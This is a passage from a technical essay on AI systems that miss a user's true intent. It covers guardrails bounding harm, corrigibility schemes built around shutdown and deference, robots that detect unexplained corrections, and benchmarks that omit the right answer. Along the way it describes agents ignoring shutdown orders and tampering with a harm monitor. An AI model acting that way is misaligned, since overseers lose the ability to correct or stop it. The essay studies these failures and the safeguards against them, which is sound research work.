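| Theory | Posterior | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |

Here it selects theory C, so its estimate is 0.90, whereas the average of the three predictions is about 0.11. Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough observations, the true probability of harm is no higher than the selected theory's estimate.

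Conversations don't produce independent observations, so an assistant would need their more general bound. It counts a theory as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all the more probable ones. Theory C's fraction is 0.10/1.00, or 0.10. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory predicts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds this figure, provided that:

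α < δ × P(true theory)

If P(true theory), the prior of the true theory, is 0.2 and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.01, so theory C counts as plausible and the guardrail again uses 0.90. If that prior is zero, α would have to be negative, which the definition doesn't allow, so the guarantee no longer applies.

The guardrail still gives an upper bound, but only on the probability of harm predicted by the theories on the assistant's list. Suppose harm means that confidential information leaves the company, and its probability is 0.01 under one of the assistant's two theories and 0.02 under the other. The guardrail reports at most 0.02, even if the draft contains the price list and harm is certain.

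Bengio and colleagues point out that their convergence result can be adapted when the true theory is missing by using the closest theories instead. For independent observations, similar reasoning could at best bound the harm that the closest theory predicts. Like the page-limit candidate, that theory may be wrong about the one event that matters.

Caution does help when the evidence cannot distinguish between two theories in the hypothesis space. For example, one theory may predict when harm occurs, and another may predict when a monitor records it. They make the same predictions while the monitor works, so more data from that period cannot favour either. If both count as plausible and the theory about actual harm treats tampering with the monitor as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

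Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a game with ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. Ten hidden weights, each 0 or 1, determined the average reward of an action, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. The agent gave all 1,024 combinations of weights the same prior, so the true combination always had a prior of 1/1,024. At δ = 0.05, the guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005.

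With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. This trade-off arose with the true weights among the many candidates, and the experiment did not test the case where they are missing. Bengio and colleagues hope, however, that future bounds will need only partial explanations rather than one correct model of everything.

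### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use the worst case to choose actions as well as to block them. Their agent receives rewards and is uncertain about how the world works. It does the following at each step:

1. It ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the top ones until they cover a share b of the total, such as 95 per cent.
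2. It finds the plan whose worst result under these models is best.
3. It lets a mentor choose the action instead if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every plan has a worst case of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. Designers don't have to describe the event or even know that it would be bad.

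The proof uses a model that is identical to the true world until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. We can call this the disaster model. As long as the event has not happened, no observation can count against the disaster model relative to the true one. If it stays among the top models, the worst case for any plan that causes the event is zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor. The bound is:

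P(the agent is the first to cause the event) ≤ (1 − b) / P(disaster model)

P(disaster model) is the prior probability of the disaster model. If it is 0.001, covering 95 per cent of the posterior guarantees nothing, because the bound is 0.05/0.001 = 50 and a probability can't exceed 1. To lower the bound to 5 per cent, the agent has to cover 99.995 per cent of the posterior.

If an assistant of this kind had never sent a price list to another company, it would take seriously a model in which doing so ended all reward, even if no one had told it that prices are confidential. However, the theorem assumes that the true environment is in the agent's set of models. The disaster model copies the true world, so an agent that cannot represent the true world usually cannot represent the disaster model either.

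Cohen and Hutter propose making the set enormous. If it includes every world that a computer program could simulate, they consider the assumption innocuous, but the agent's calculations become intractable. They hope that practical approximations will preserve the results. An approximation that tracks only a few models would bring back the problem of candidates that nobody generates. The guarantee also doesn't protect against harmful events that have already happened or that the mentor causes.

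### LawZero's disinterested predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design called Scientist AI, which the AI safety organisation LawZero is developing. Its central component estimates the probability that statements about the world are true, and developers never train it on the effects of its own answers. The training data distinguish facts from what people say. For instance, "the user wrote that the report is too long" is an observation, while "the report is too long" is a hypothesis that may help explain it. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted risk of harm too much.

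The design still requires at least one correct model of the world in its hypothesis space, and gives every model in the space a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that natural language, mathematics and computer code can together express every known scientific model. The system can therefore probably express a user's intent, but it must also generate that intent as a hypothesis. A component called the Explainer proposes a small set of hypotheses for each question. In the example above, the rules would require the Explainer to include the statement that the report is too long, but wouldn't require it to include the statement that the user is worried about the price list.

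The 2026 paper also has a condition called *semantic coverage*, under which the predictor does not confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data logically require it. This would protect the user with the confidential report if it held for requests like theirs. However, the paper assumes that enough data and computation will produce semantic coverage, and recommends that developers test for it in any real system.

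The safety theorem instead covers the risk that training might produce a predictor that systematically underestimates harm across many questions. It measures safety against the ideal posterior rather than the truth, and it excludes errors due to a lack of data. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether that posterior recognises the relevant hazards.

### Rules of deference that do not depend on the inferred objective

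Carey's hard-coded shutdown worked because it did not depend on the system's estimate of what the person wanted. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends this idea by giving an agent five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward deferring to a person, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The scores' weights are far enough apart that a gain on the task cannot make up for a failure to defer.

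Suppose the task score lies between −10 and 10 and has a weight of 1, while deference, truthfulness and low impact have weights of 43, 22 and 21. An agent scores +1 for deference if it waits for approval and −1 if it acts without it, so waiting is worth 2 × 43 = 86 points. Acting could gain at most 85 points on the other three scores: 44 for truthfulness, 21 for low impact and 20 for the task. The agent therefore waits, however badly it has misunderstood the task. In Carey's game, by contrast, a mistaken reward of 54 could outweigh the order to shut down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for ranking goals in this way, with non-Archimedean utilities, under which no amount of a lesser good outweighs a greater one.

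This avoids the problem of the missing objective for deference, but it does not ensure a good result, because an agent can be perfectly corrigible and still do harm. To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi assumes that switching the agent off is not harmful on average, and that the overseer always switches it off when the available information suggests that letting it act would be worse. A user who approves a ten-page draft without noticing the price list on page seven may not satisfy the second condition.

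The five scores also have to come from somewhere. If the agent learns them, the probability that it acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step in a single round is at most:

C × (planning error + 4 × model error)

C depends on the gaps between the weights. If C is 2 and both errors are 0.01, the limit is 10 per cent. But the model error is the largest error in any possible situation, not the average, so one overlooked situation can make the limit useless. For example, the score for irreversible effects measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. Sending the price list to another company would lower this score only if one of those goals depended on keeping the list secret.

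*Corrigibility Transformation*, another recent proposal, also avoids relying on the inferred objective. It describes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing the modified goal shuts down when someone presses the button and neither prevents nor causes the press. As with Nayebi's design, the underlying goal can still be wrong, so someone has to notice the mistake and press the button.

An agent that waits for approval before every action also takes up much of the time it was supposed to save. *The Oversight Game* therefore studies when an agent should ask and when a person should check, given people's limited capacity for oversight, without trying to learn what the person wants. To apply any such rule, an assistant needs some sign that a particular request is risky. If all its candidate intents favour sending the report, its posterior contains no such sign.

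## Detecting a missing hypothesis from poor fit

An assistant whose candidate intents all favour sending the report can still notice that none of them explains the user's behaviour well. The message "legal has to see it first" was very unlikely whether the user wanted to meet a page limit or write for a lay reader. If a person keeps doing things that are improbable under every hypothesis, the hypothesis space is probably wrong.

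Bayesian updating does not check whether any of the hypotheses fits the data well. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) argues that researchers therefore have to test separately whether a model is so wrong that they can't trust its conclusions.

### Estimating confidence along with the objective

In the noisily rational model, β sets how closely a person's choices follow an objective, and designers usually fix it in advance. To apply the principle, Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β together with the objective and use it as a measure of *situational confidence*. A high β for an objective means that the objective explains the person's behaviour well. If β is low for every objective the robot considers, the behaviour looks close to random under all of them.

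The robot keeps a joint belief b(θ, β), which gives a probability to each combination of an objective θ and a confidence β. After the person's input u, it updates this belief:

b′(θ, β) = P(u | θ, β) b(θ, β) / ( Σ P(u | θ′, β′) b(θ′, β′) )

This is Bayes' rule applied to pairs. The weights in each objective must have the same overall size, because doubling them all and halving β would leave the predictions unchanged.

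Suppose the assistant repeatedly offers a user two drafts, one shorter and one plainer. For a user with a page limit, the shorter draft costs 1 less than the plainer one, and for a user writing for a lay reader it costs 1 more. If the user picks the shorter draft in a share s of the choices, the β that best fits a page limit is:

β = log( s / (1 − s) )

If a user picks the shorter draft in 95 of 100 choices, the best-fitting β is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. If the user picks it in 55 of 100, β is about 0.20. The lay-reader intent fits worse in both cases, and its best-fitting β is 0.

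Low confidence also limits what the assistant learns. With β fixed at 3, the 55 choices out of 100 would make the page limit about ten trillion times as probable as the lay reader. If β can instead be either 0 or 3, and the four combinations of intent and β have equal priors, the same choices put nearly all the probability on β = 0. Both intents make identical predictions at β = 0, so each still has a probability of one half. After 95 choices out of 100, nearly all the probability is on a page limit with β = 3.

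The robot flags a problem if the most probable β is below a threshold for every objective. Bobu and colleagues suggest using a few simulated examples to set the threshold, since only the relative size of β is meaningful. The right response depends on the task. A robot carrying something with a person can stop and ask, while one that works alone and gets an occasional push can ignore the push and carry on.

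### A careless person or a missing intent

A confidence of 0.20 doesn't explain why the fit is poor. The user may have a page limit and click carelessly, or may choose carefully for a reason the assistant has not considered. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of how people choose.

Looking at where the unexpected choices occur helps. Suppose only the shorter draft leaves out the client price list in 50 of the 100 pairs, and only the plainer draft does in the other 50. The table shows how often two users might pick the shorter draft.

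| User | Shorter draft omits the list | Plainer draft omits the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a page limit and chooses carelessly | 28 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 55 of 100 |
| Worries about confidentiality | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 55 of 100 |

Both users have an overall β of 0.20 for the page limit. For the careless user, β is also low in each half. For the worried user, β is about 3.9 in the first half, and no positive β fits the second half. In this model, carelessness can move a user's choices closer to 50 per cent but not past it, so a user who consistently picks the more expensive option probably has another reason. Random carelessness would produce a split this uneven less than one time in a billion.

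Clustered errors still don't prove that an intent is missing. They may come from a consistent bias, such as always picking the draft on the left. The assistant might also decide that the user alternates between meeting a page limit and writing for a lay reader, since the lay-reader intent explains the second half fairly well. To find the pattern, the assistant has to sort the choices by something related to the price list, such as document type, but it doesn't need to know why this matters.

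### Experiments with a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide a robot arm as it moved a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot could represent three objectives: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and avoiding the laptop. It compared 19 ways of weighting them at nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

| Instruction to participants | Could the robot represent it? | What the robot inferred |
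|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High confidence in the right objective for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low confidence in every objective |
| The same, with the person in a different position | No | High confidence in avoiding the laptop for some demonstrations, low confidence in everything for others |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, but the right objective from all 12 |

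The last two rows contain opposite mistakes. In the third, some routes that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot wrongly concluded that the aim was to avoid the laptop. In the fourth, the best route under the robot's formula drops at once to just above the table and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which made them look careless to the robot. Combining all the demonstrations fixed the fourth case but only partly fixed the third, where the robot still favoured the laptop explanation, though with less confidence.

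When someone pushes a moving arm, the full joint update is too slow. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, introduced a faster method. The robot measures how much the push changed the features it knows about, then works out the gentlest push that would have had the same effect:

β = k / ( 2 (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²) )

Here u is the actual push, u\* is the gentlest one, ‖u‖² is the squared strength of a push, and k is the number of dimensions a push has, taken here as seven for an arm with seven joints. If the actual push has a squared strength of 10 and the gentlest has 9.5, β is 7. If the gentlest has 3 instead, β is 0.5. Someone who wants the cup lower will push down, so if they push mostly sideways and the cup drops a little, they probably wanted something else.

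The robot then estimates the probability p that a feature it knows about explains the push. To calibrate this, the researchers recorded pushes from twelve people whose aims they knew. The robot scales its learning by p:

new weights = old weights − α × p × (change in features)

The constant α sets the size of a normal update. At p = 1 the robot learns as usual, and at p = 0 it ignores the push. In the calibration data, β was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature that the person was correcting. Pushes meant to correct unknown features also noticeably changed the known ones, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned the wrong thing.

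Another twelve people then corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The robot could represent the problem in only half of the tasks. Each person tried a version that estimated β and one that assumed every push was about something it could represent. The researchers measured how far the robot's final behaviour was from the right behaviour, and how much its weights varied during learning.

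When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β significantly reduced both measures (p-values of 0.001 and 0.0025). When it had the feature, neither measure differed significantly. Participants reported less unintended learning, but did not report that the robot understood them or completed the task any better. This is unsurprising, since ignoring a push meant to correct the cup's angle prevents a wrong lesson but doesn't correct the angle. The study was small, and the researchers told participants exactly what to teach, whereas real users may have several aims at once.

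Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, used the same idea to decide how much a robot should help someone who steers it by remote control. The user's share of control is 1/β, capped at 1, so the user has full control at a β of 0.5 and a quarter of it at a β of 4. In one test, the arm moved towards a goal that the robot did not know. The robot's posterior for one of the known goals quickly rose to almost 1, so a system relying on it would have taken over completely. But confidence in every known goal stayed so low that the 1/β rule would have left the user in full control.

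### Checking orders during a trial period

Milli and colleagues, who found that robots with missing features obey too little, propose a way to detect the problem early. Their check uses a robot that picks the weights under which the person's orders are most probable. If this robot has received only one order, it will follow it as long as some set of weights makes that order the best action. With the right features, it should therefore be willing to follow nearly every order when it considers each one separately. The check has four steps:

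1. The robot obeys every order during a trial period.
2. For each order, it works out what it would have done if this had been the first order it ever received.
3. It calculates the share of orders that it would have followed.
4. If the share is well below 1, it keeps obeying after the trial. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimate of what the person wants.

In simulations with a trial of ten orders, robots that used this check earned more reward than those that did not when features were missing, and did just as well when none were missing. The check does not suit a robot that averages over a posterior, because the prior may lead such a robot to reject a first order even when it has all the right features.

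The check also has little power when a robot has many features. In the simulations, the person chose among ten actions and cared about ten features. With nine or more independent features, each of the ten actions is the best under some set of weights. A robot that lacked only one of the ten features would still have nine, so it would always pass.

Carey's more general objection is that a robot which mistakes two actions for one can predict a person perfectly and still do the wrong thing. Measures of fit cannot detect a distinction that the system's records leave out. If the action the robot fails to recognise is shutting down, it could pass the trial and then ignore every order to shut down. An assistant would make the same mistake if it recorded every deletion as "made the document shorter", because a user who kept deleting price lists would then look the same as a user with a page limit.

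### Posterior predictive checks

Statisticians test the fit of Bayesian models more generally with *posterior predictive checks*. They fit the model, simulate many new datasets from it and compare these with the real data. To make the comparison, they choose a summary of the data, T, and calculate:

p = P( T(simulated data) ≥ T(real data) | real data )

A value near 0 or 1 means that the model rarely produces data like the real data in that respect.

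The result depends heavily on which summary T is used. Suppose the assistant has fitted a page limit with a β of 0.20 to the choices of the user who worries about confidentiality. If T is the total number of shorter drafts, the simulations average about 55, the same as the real total, so p is close to 0.5 and nothing looks wrong. If T is the difference between the two halves of the data, the real value is 49 − 6 = 43, while the simulated differences seldom exceed 10, so the model clearly fails the check.

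*Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) gives a similar example, in which a check on the average returns 0.5 whether the data follow the assumed bell curve or a distribution with far more extreme values. These checks also use the same data to fit and test the model. According to *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)* (2024), this makes their results bunch around 0.5, so a poor model can look acceptable. Holding back some data for testing avoids the double use.

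Someone still has to choose the summary. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) considers this a more fundamental difficulty, because each kind of error needs its own test. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) agrees that there is no general way to choose, but recommends comparing groups that the model does not include, such as the two halves. It also recommends severe tests, the idea that Davey borrowed from Mayo. Here, these are checks that are likely to fail if the model would mislead us about what matters most. For the assistant, a severe test would be to check whether the user still accepts a short draft that contains the price list.

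### Why flexible models hide missing intents

A larger hypothesis space is more likely to contain a wrong hypothesis that fits. Suppose the pairs in which only the plainer draft omits the price list all come from sales reports. An assistant that can learn a separate preference for each type of document will conclude that the user wants sales reports in plain language and everything else short. This rule explains nearly all of the choices, so confidence is high, the clustered errors disappear, and the model passes the check it failed before. The rule fails only when a price list appears in another type of document.

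Bobu and colleagues consider this the biggest limitation of their method. The extra input they recommend has to be varied. In the example, a hundred more sales reports would not help, but a few contracts with price lists might. Milli and colleagues' advice to include more features therefore has another drawback, because it makes the system less likely to notice if the right intent is still missing.

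### Teaching the robot what it lacked

A poor fit does not show a system which hypothesis is missing. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a failed posterior predictive check may give little guidance on building a better model. A robot can, however, ask the person who corrected it what it is missing.

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) introduced *feature traces*, a new kind of input for teaching a robot a missing feature. The robot asks for these traces if a correction produces low confidence. Each trace is a movement that starts where the feature is strongest and ends where it is weakest. To teach a robot to avoid a laptop, a person places its arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions.

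A neural network learns the feature by comparing positions. Earlier positions in a trace should score higher than later ones, all starting points should score about the same as each other, and all end points should score about the same as each other. A few traces provide many comparisons, since a trace with 39 recorded positions, the average in the experiments, contains 741 pairs. The robot then adds the new feature with an initial weight of zero and learns the weight from the correction it could not explain.

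In tests on a physical arm, this method recovered the true reward more accurately than a neural network that learned from full demonstrations, even though the demonstrations contained more data. Twelve people with technical backgrounds taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces per feature. Their features were much closer in quality to experts' features than to random ones. But the researchers told them which features to teach, so the study did not test whether people can identify what a robot has misunderstood. Some concerns, such as comfort, may be too abstract to demonstrate with an arm.

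A later version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also covers robots that learn from demonstrations. A person teaches the robot each feature separately, then demonstrates how to combine them. Zurek and colleagues' robot instead adds whole intents. When its confidence is low, it returns control to the user, then asks for a few demonstrations of the new task, such as pouring from a cup, and adds the learned intent to its list. When the user did the task again, the robot became more confident in the new intent and began to help.

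*Robots That Know What to Ask* measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations to find those that a robot has but has not learned well. If someone carrying a cup passes a laptop at very different distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy keeping the cup upright. The demonstrations cannot distinguish these explanations, so the robot says what it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two movements. In simulation, the robot's behaviour after five such questions scored 13 per cent higher on average than with the standard method. In a study with twelve people, telling participants which feature to focus on improved the robot's learning further, though some wanted to weigh all the features together.

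### Poor fit in conversations

The robots in these two studies use a language model only to judge which features on a given list are relevant, so the model cannot add a missing feature. The early dialogue program by Ma and colleagues is a closer counterpart for language. It looks for new goals when the user's words fit someone with no specified goal better than someone with any of the listed goals.

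This comparison is necessary because any particular sentence is improbable. Even a user with a page limit is unlikely to choose any one exact wording, and longer messages are less probable still. Suppose someone with no specified goal would write "legal has to see it first" with a probability of 0.01. Its probabilities under the assistant's two candidate intents were 0.001 and 0.003, both below this baseline, so the assistant should look for another intent. The earlier remark about an outside recipient had probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 under the same candidates. If the baseline for that remark is 0.05, both probabilities exceed it and the assistant detects no problem, although the true intent is missing there too.

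The search for a better candidate can also end too early. After the message about legal, a language model might propose that the user wants the report in formal legal language. If the message has a probability of 0.05 under that intent, which is above the baseline, the assistant stops looking and leaves the price list in the draft.

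## Tests in which the right answer is not among the options

An ordinary accuracy test doesn't measure how often an assistant misses the true intent. Many such tests are multiple-choice, with the right answer among the options. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* that a model can then answer correctly by ruling out the worse options, without having to recognise the right one.

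To measure how much this helps, they merged the options from several questions about the same passage into one list and asked models to match each question with its answer. Five questions with four options each give a list of 20, so the options for each question include the right answers to the other four. A model that recognises the right answer should score just as well with the merged list. On one set of questions about long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell only from 95.5 to 92.3 per cent, but the score of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4 to 46.7 per cent.

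A multiple-choice test about the forty-page report would have the same flaw. If "remove the confidential material" is one of the options, the assistant doesn't have to come up with it, which is the step it fails at. Tests without options avoid this, but they usually score only the final answer. Since accuracy is coverage multiplied by ranking, the developer can't tell from a low score which of the two to improve.

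### Scoring coverage and ranking separately

A test can separate the two if the system has to commit to its candidates first:

1. The evaluator finds out what each user wanted and keeps this from the system.
2. The system writes down its candidate intents, with a probability for each, before it answers.
3. The evaluator scores coverage, the share of requests for which the list includes the true intent.
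4. The evaluator scores ranking only on those requests, as the share in which the true intent comes first.
5. For the other requests, the evaluator records the system's confidence in its top candidate, and whether it asked a question or went ahead.

The table shows invented results for two assistants that each handled 200 requests.

| Invented numbers | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 57% | 57% |
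| Coverage | 120 of 200 (60%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Ranking, where the true intent is on the list | 114 of 120 (95%) | 114 of 180 (63%) |
| Mean confidence, where the true intent is on the list | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Mean confidence, where it is missing | 0.93 | 0.45 |

An accuracy test cannot distinguish these assistants, even though A needs to search more widely and B needs to rank better. A is also more dangerous, because it is just as confident when the true intent is missing, so neither the user nor the developer gets a warning.

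When the true intent is missing from the system's list, the evaluator can add it and have the system rank the candidates again. If the true intent now comes first, a wider search would have been enough. If it doesn't, the system both failed to generate the true intent and ranked it too low.

This design has three practical difficulties. Someone has to decide whether a candidate such as "make it suitable for outsiders" matches the intent "remove the client prices". A reasonable rule is to count a match if acting on the candidate would have satisfied the user, and to have people judge this without seeing the ranking. Asking for a list can also make a model search more widely than usual, so the evaluator should run the same requests without asking for one and check whether the final answers change. Finally, the evaluator needs a separate coverage figure for each kind of request, which takes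 a large sample. Even the 60 per cent for assistant A, based on all 200 requests, has a margin of error of about 7 points.

### Hidden goals in planning problems

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether language models can find goals that a person has left out. They generated 500 planning problems, 100 each about stacking blocks, serving children's snacks, delivering packages, operating rovers and operating satellites. In each problem, a person has several goals but has given the robot only some of them. For example, the person wants block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4 and the robot holding block 2, but has given the robot only the first goal.

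The person is also wrong about the starting state, so their plan may not work. The model received this plan, the starting state the person assumed, the real starting state and the rules for every action. It had to name all the person's goals. In a second experiment, it first wrote questions for a simulated user, played by a DeepSeek model that knew the true goals.

The table gives the results without and with these answers. The final question had the same wording in both cases. A problem counts as fully solved only if the model named every goal and added no others.

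| Domain | Hidden goals found, Gemma 4 26B | Fully solved, Gemma 4 26B | Hidden goals found, Qwen3.5-27B | Fully solved, Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 33% → 66% | 13% → 42% | 44% → 47% | 19% → 27% |
| Snacks | 49% → 55% | 20% → 18% | 52% → 48% | 24% → 13% |
| Deliveries | 37% → 52% | 31% → 32% | 66% → 57% | 39% → 31% |
| Rovers | 48% → 60% | 22% → 21% | 75% → 70% | 52% → 37% |
| Satellites | 30% → 37% | 4% → 8% | 55% → 51% | 12% → 11% |

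Asking questions helped Gemma find more hidden goals in every domain, but helped Qwen only in the blocks domain. In the other domains, questions did little to raise the share of problems fully solved, and often lowered it for Qwen. One reason is that both models added unwanted goals more often after receiving answers. For Qwen, the share of responses with unwanted goals rose from 11 to 36 per cent. No model asked a question unless the prompt told it to. Sikes and Sreedharan also tried Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.3 70B, but both ran out of time or space on most problems. Mistral completed enough problems only in the blocks domain, where the share it fully solved rose from 3 to 7 per cent.

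These models are far from the strongest available. The task was also easier than ordinary intent inference in one respect, because the true goals were always part of the final state of the person's plan, which the model could work out from the information it had. If that state has twelve facts and the robot already knows that two of them are goals, the other ten allow 1,024 combinations, which a short program could list. A model could not get from the request "shorten this report" to the client price list by a calculation like this.

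The task was harder in another respect, because the researchers chose the goals at random and the models could not draw on what people usually want. Some facts in the final state may also be side effects of the plan, with nothing to show that the person doesn't care about them. Because Sikes and Sreedharan scored only final answers, their figures combine coverage and ranking. A model that missed a goal may never have considered it, or may have considered it and rejected it.

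### Multiple-choice questions with the right option removed

When a multiple-choice question omits the right answer, the only correct response is to reject all the options. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answer from 1,118 ten-option maths questions. They told nine models to choose one of the nine remaining options, or to abstain if none was valid. The models still chose an option in 9.9 to 52.2 per cent of cases.

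A model may choose a wrong option because it can't do the maths, so Kim and Jung looked separately at the questions each model had answered correctly in all three attempts with the right option present. When the right option was missing, GPT-5 still chose a wrong one on 10.2 per cent of these questions, Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4 per cent and GPT-4.1-nano on 45.5 per cent. So models sometimes fail even when they can find the answer. In a smaller test on a mix of subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 42.2 per cent of the questions it had reliably solved.

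The size of the penalty made almost no difference. The scoring rule gave 4 points for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above 20 per cent. That threshold is 11 per cent with a penalty of 0.5 and 33 per cent with a penalty of 2. A model that weighed the risk should therefore guess less as the penalty rises, but GPT-5-mini's guessing rate on solved questions was 13.1, 12.8 and 13.2 per cent across the three penalties. The warning about invalid options had a much larger effect. When the instructions mentioned the penalty but left out the warning, Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate rose from 9.1 to 31.2 per cent. Users seldom warn an assistant that its interpretations may all be wrong.

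Models gave wrong answers even more often when right answers were removed from a merged list. Eltahir and colleagues deleted two of the five right answers from each list and allowed models to reply "none". Seven of the eight models with downloadable weights still answered at least 87 per cent of the questions whose right answers had been deleted. All the models had to answer with little or no reasoning, which may have raised these rates. A model's accuracy on the remaining questions did not reliably predict how often it would answer the unanswerable ones. Two Gemini models each got 75 per cent of the remaining questions right, but one answered 28 per cent of the unanswerable questions and the other answered 70 per cent.

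A high abstention rate can also mislead, because a model may abstain whether or not the right answer is listed. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, checked for this by asking each of 194 questions about Arctic research in two versions. One listed the right answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. Both included an option to abstain. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 74.1 per cent of the questions without a right answer, but also on 63.0 per cent of those with one. Across eight recent models, removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of only 5.05 percentage points, and the change was statistically significant for two of them, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

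Part of the explanation is that the questions were hard. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra almost never abstained, and its scores imply that it chose the right answer only about half the time when that answer was among the options. A model that lacks information about a finding is unlikely to detect that the finding is missing. An assistant often lacks information about a user's private reasons too, so these results may be more relevant to intents than results on maths problems the models could solve.

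The tests so far record what models choose, but not how confident they are. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, measured the confidence of three *decision models*, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. On human-rights cases with exactly one violated article among ten, their average confidence, measured across levels of confidence, was within 1 to 3 percentage points of their accuracy. On cases in which none of the ten articles applied, their mean confidence was still 0.83 to 0.87. When the task was to pick a software tool and no listed tool was suitable, it was 0.74 to 0.80. A developer who had tested these models only on lists with a right answer would have had good reason to trust their probabilities, but would have been badly misled about lists without one.

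One of the three models, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, sometimes refused to answer, including for nearly half of the lists that Munot had filled with random options. The averages exclude these refusals. When the other options were random, adding "none of the above" also helped, and the models chose it at least 93 per cent of the time. On the human-rights cases, where the wrong articles were more plausible, they chose it only 7 to 37 per cent of the time. An assistant's own candidates are usually plausible too, because it proposes ones that seem to fit.

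### Requests outside a system's known intents

Developers of customer-service systems have long worked on a related problem called *out-of-scope detection*. These systems sort each request into one of a fixed set of intents, such as checking a balance, and the problem is to detect requests that match none of them. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) compared RoBERTa, a classifier they trained on thousands of labelled requests, with Claude Haiku 4.5, which received only the list of intents. The test had 4,500 requests that matched one of 150 intents and 1,000 that matched none.

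| | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on requests with a known intent | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| Out-of-scope requests detected | 58.1% | 85.6% |

The overall scores are statistically tied, so a developer who relied on them would not learn that RoBERTa misses almost three times as many out-of-scope requests as Claude. The tie depends on the proportion of such requests in the test. If they made up half of it, Claude would lead by about ten points.

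Rodrigues and Vas also trained a classifier on half of the intents and tested it on both halves. It scored 96.8 per cent on the intents it was trained on and zero on the others, because it had no way to output them. Claude only needed a list of the right intents, and with it scored about 94 per cent on both halves.

A developer can also reject requests on which the system has low confidence, but this also turns away some in-scope requests. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) reports results for a threshold that kept errors on in-scope requests near 5 per cent. One commercially hosted decision model accepted 92 per cent of in-scope requests and 31 per cent of out-of-scope ones. A smaller model, Kev-9B, accepted 1.5 per cent of out-of-scope requests but rejected 39 per cent of in-scope ones. Giving the hosted model an out-of-scope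 option lowered its acceptance of out-of-scope requests to 19.5 per cent and hardly affected in-scope requests.

Out-of-scope requests are usually recognizable by their subject. A request for a pancake recipe, for example, matches none of a banking system's intents. But "Shorten this report" matches an intent of every writing assistant, so any of these tests would count it as in scope. High detection rates are therefore little evidence that a system can detect conditions that a familiar request leaves unstated.

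### Benchmarks of abstention

Abstention benchmarks cover more reasons not to go ahead with a request. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) draws on 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some lack a necessary fact, as when an owner who knows a drug's dose per kilogram asks how much to give a dog but doesn't mention the dog's weight. In others, the user's meaning is unclear. A model counted as abstaining if it stated uncertainty or asked for clarification.

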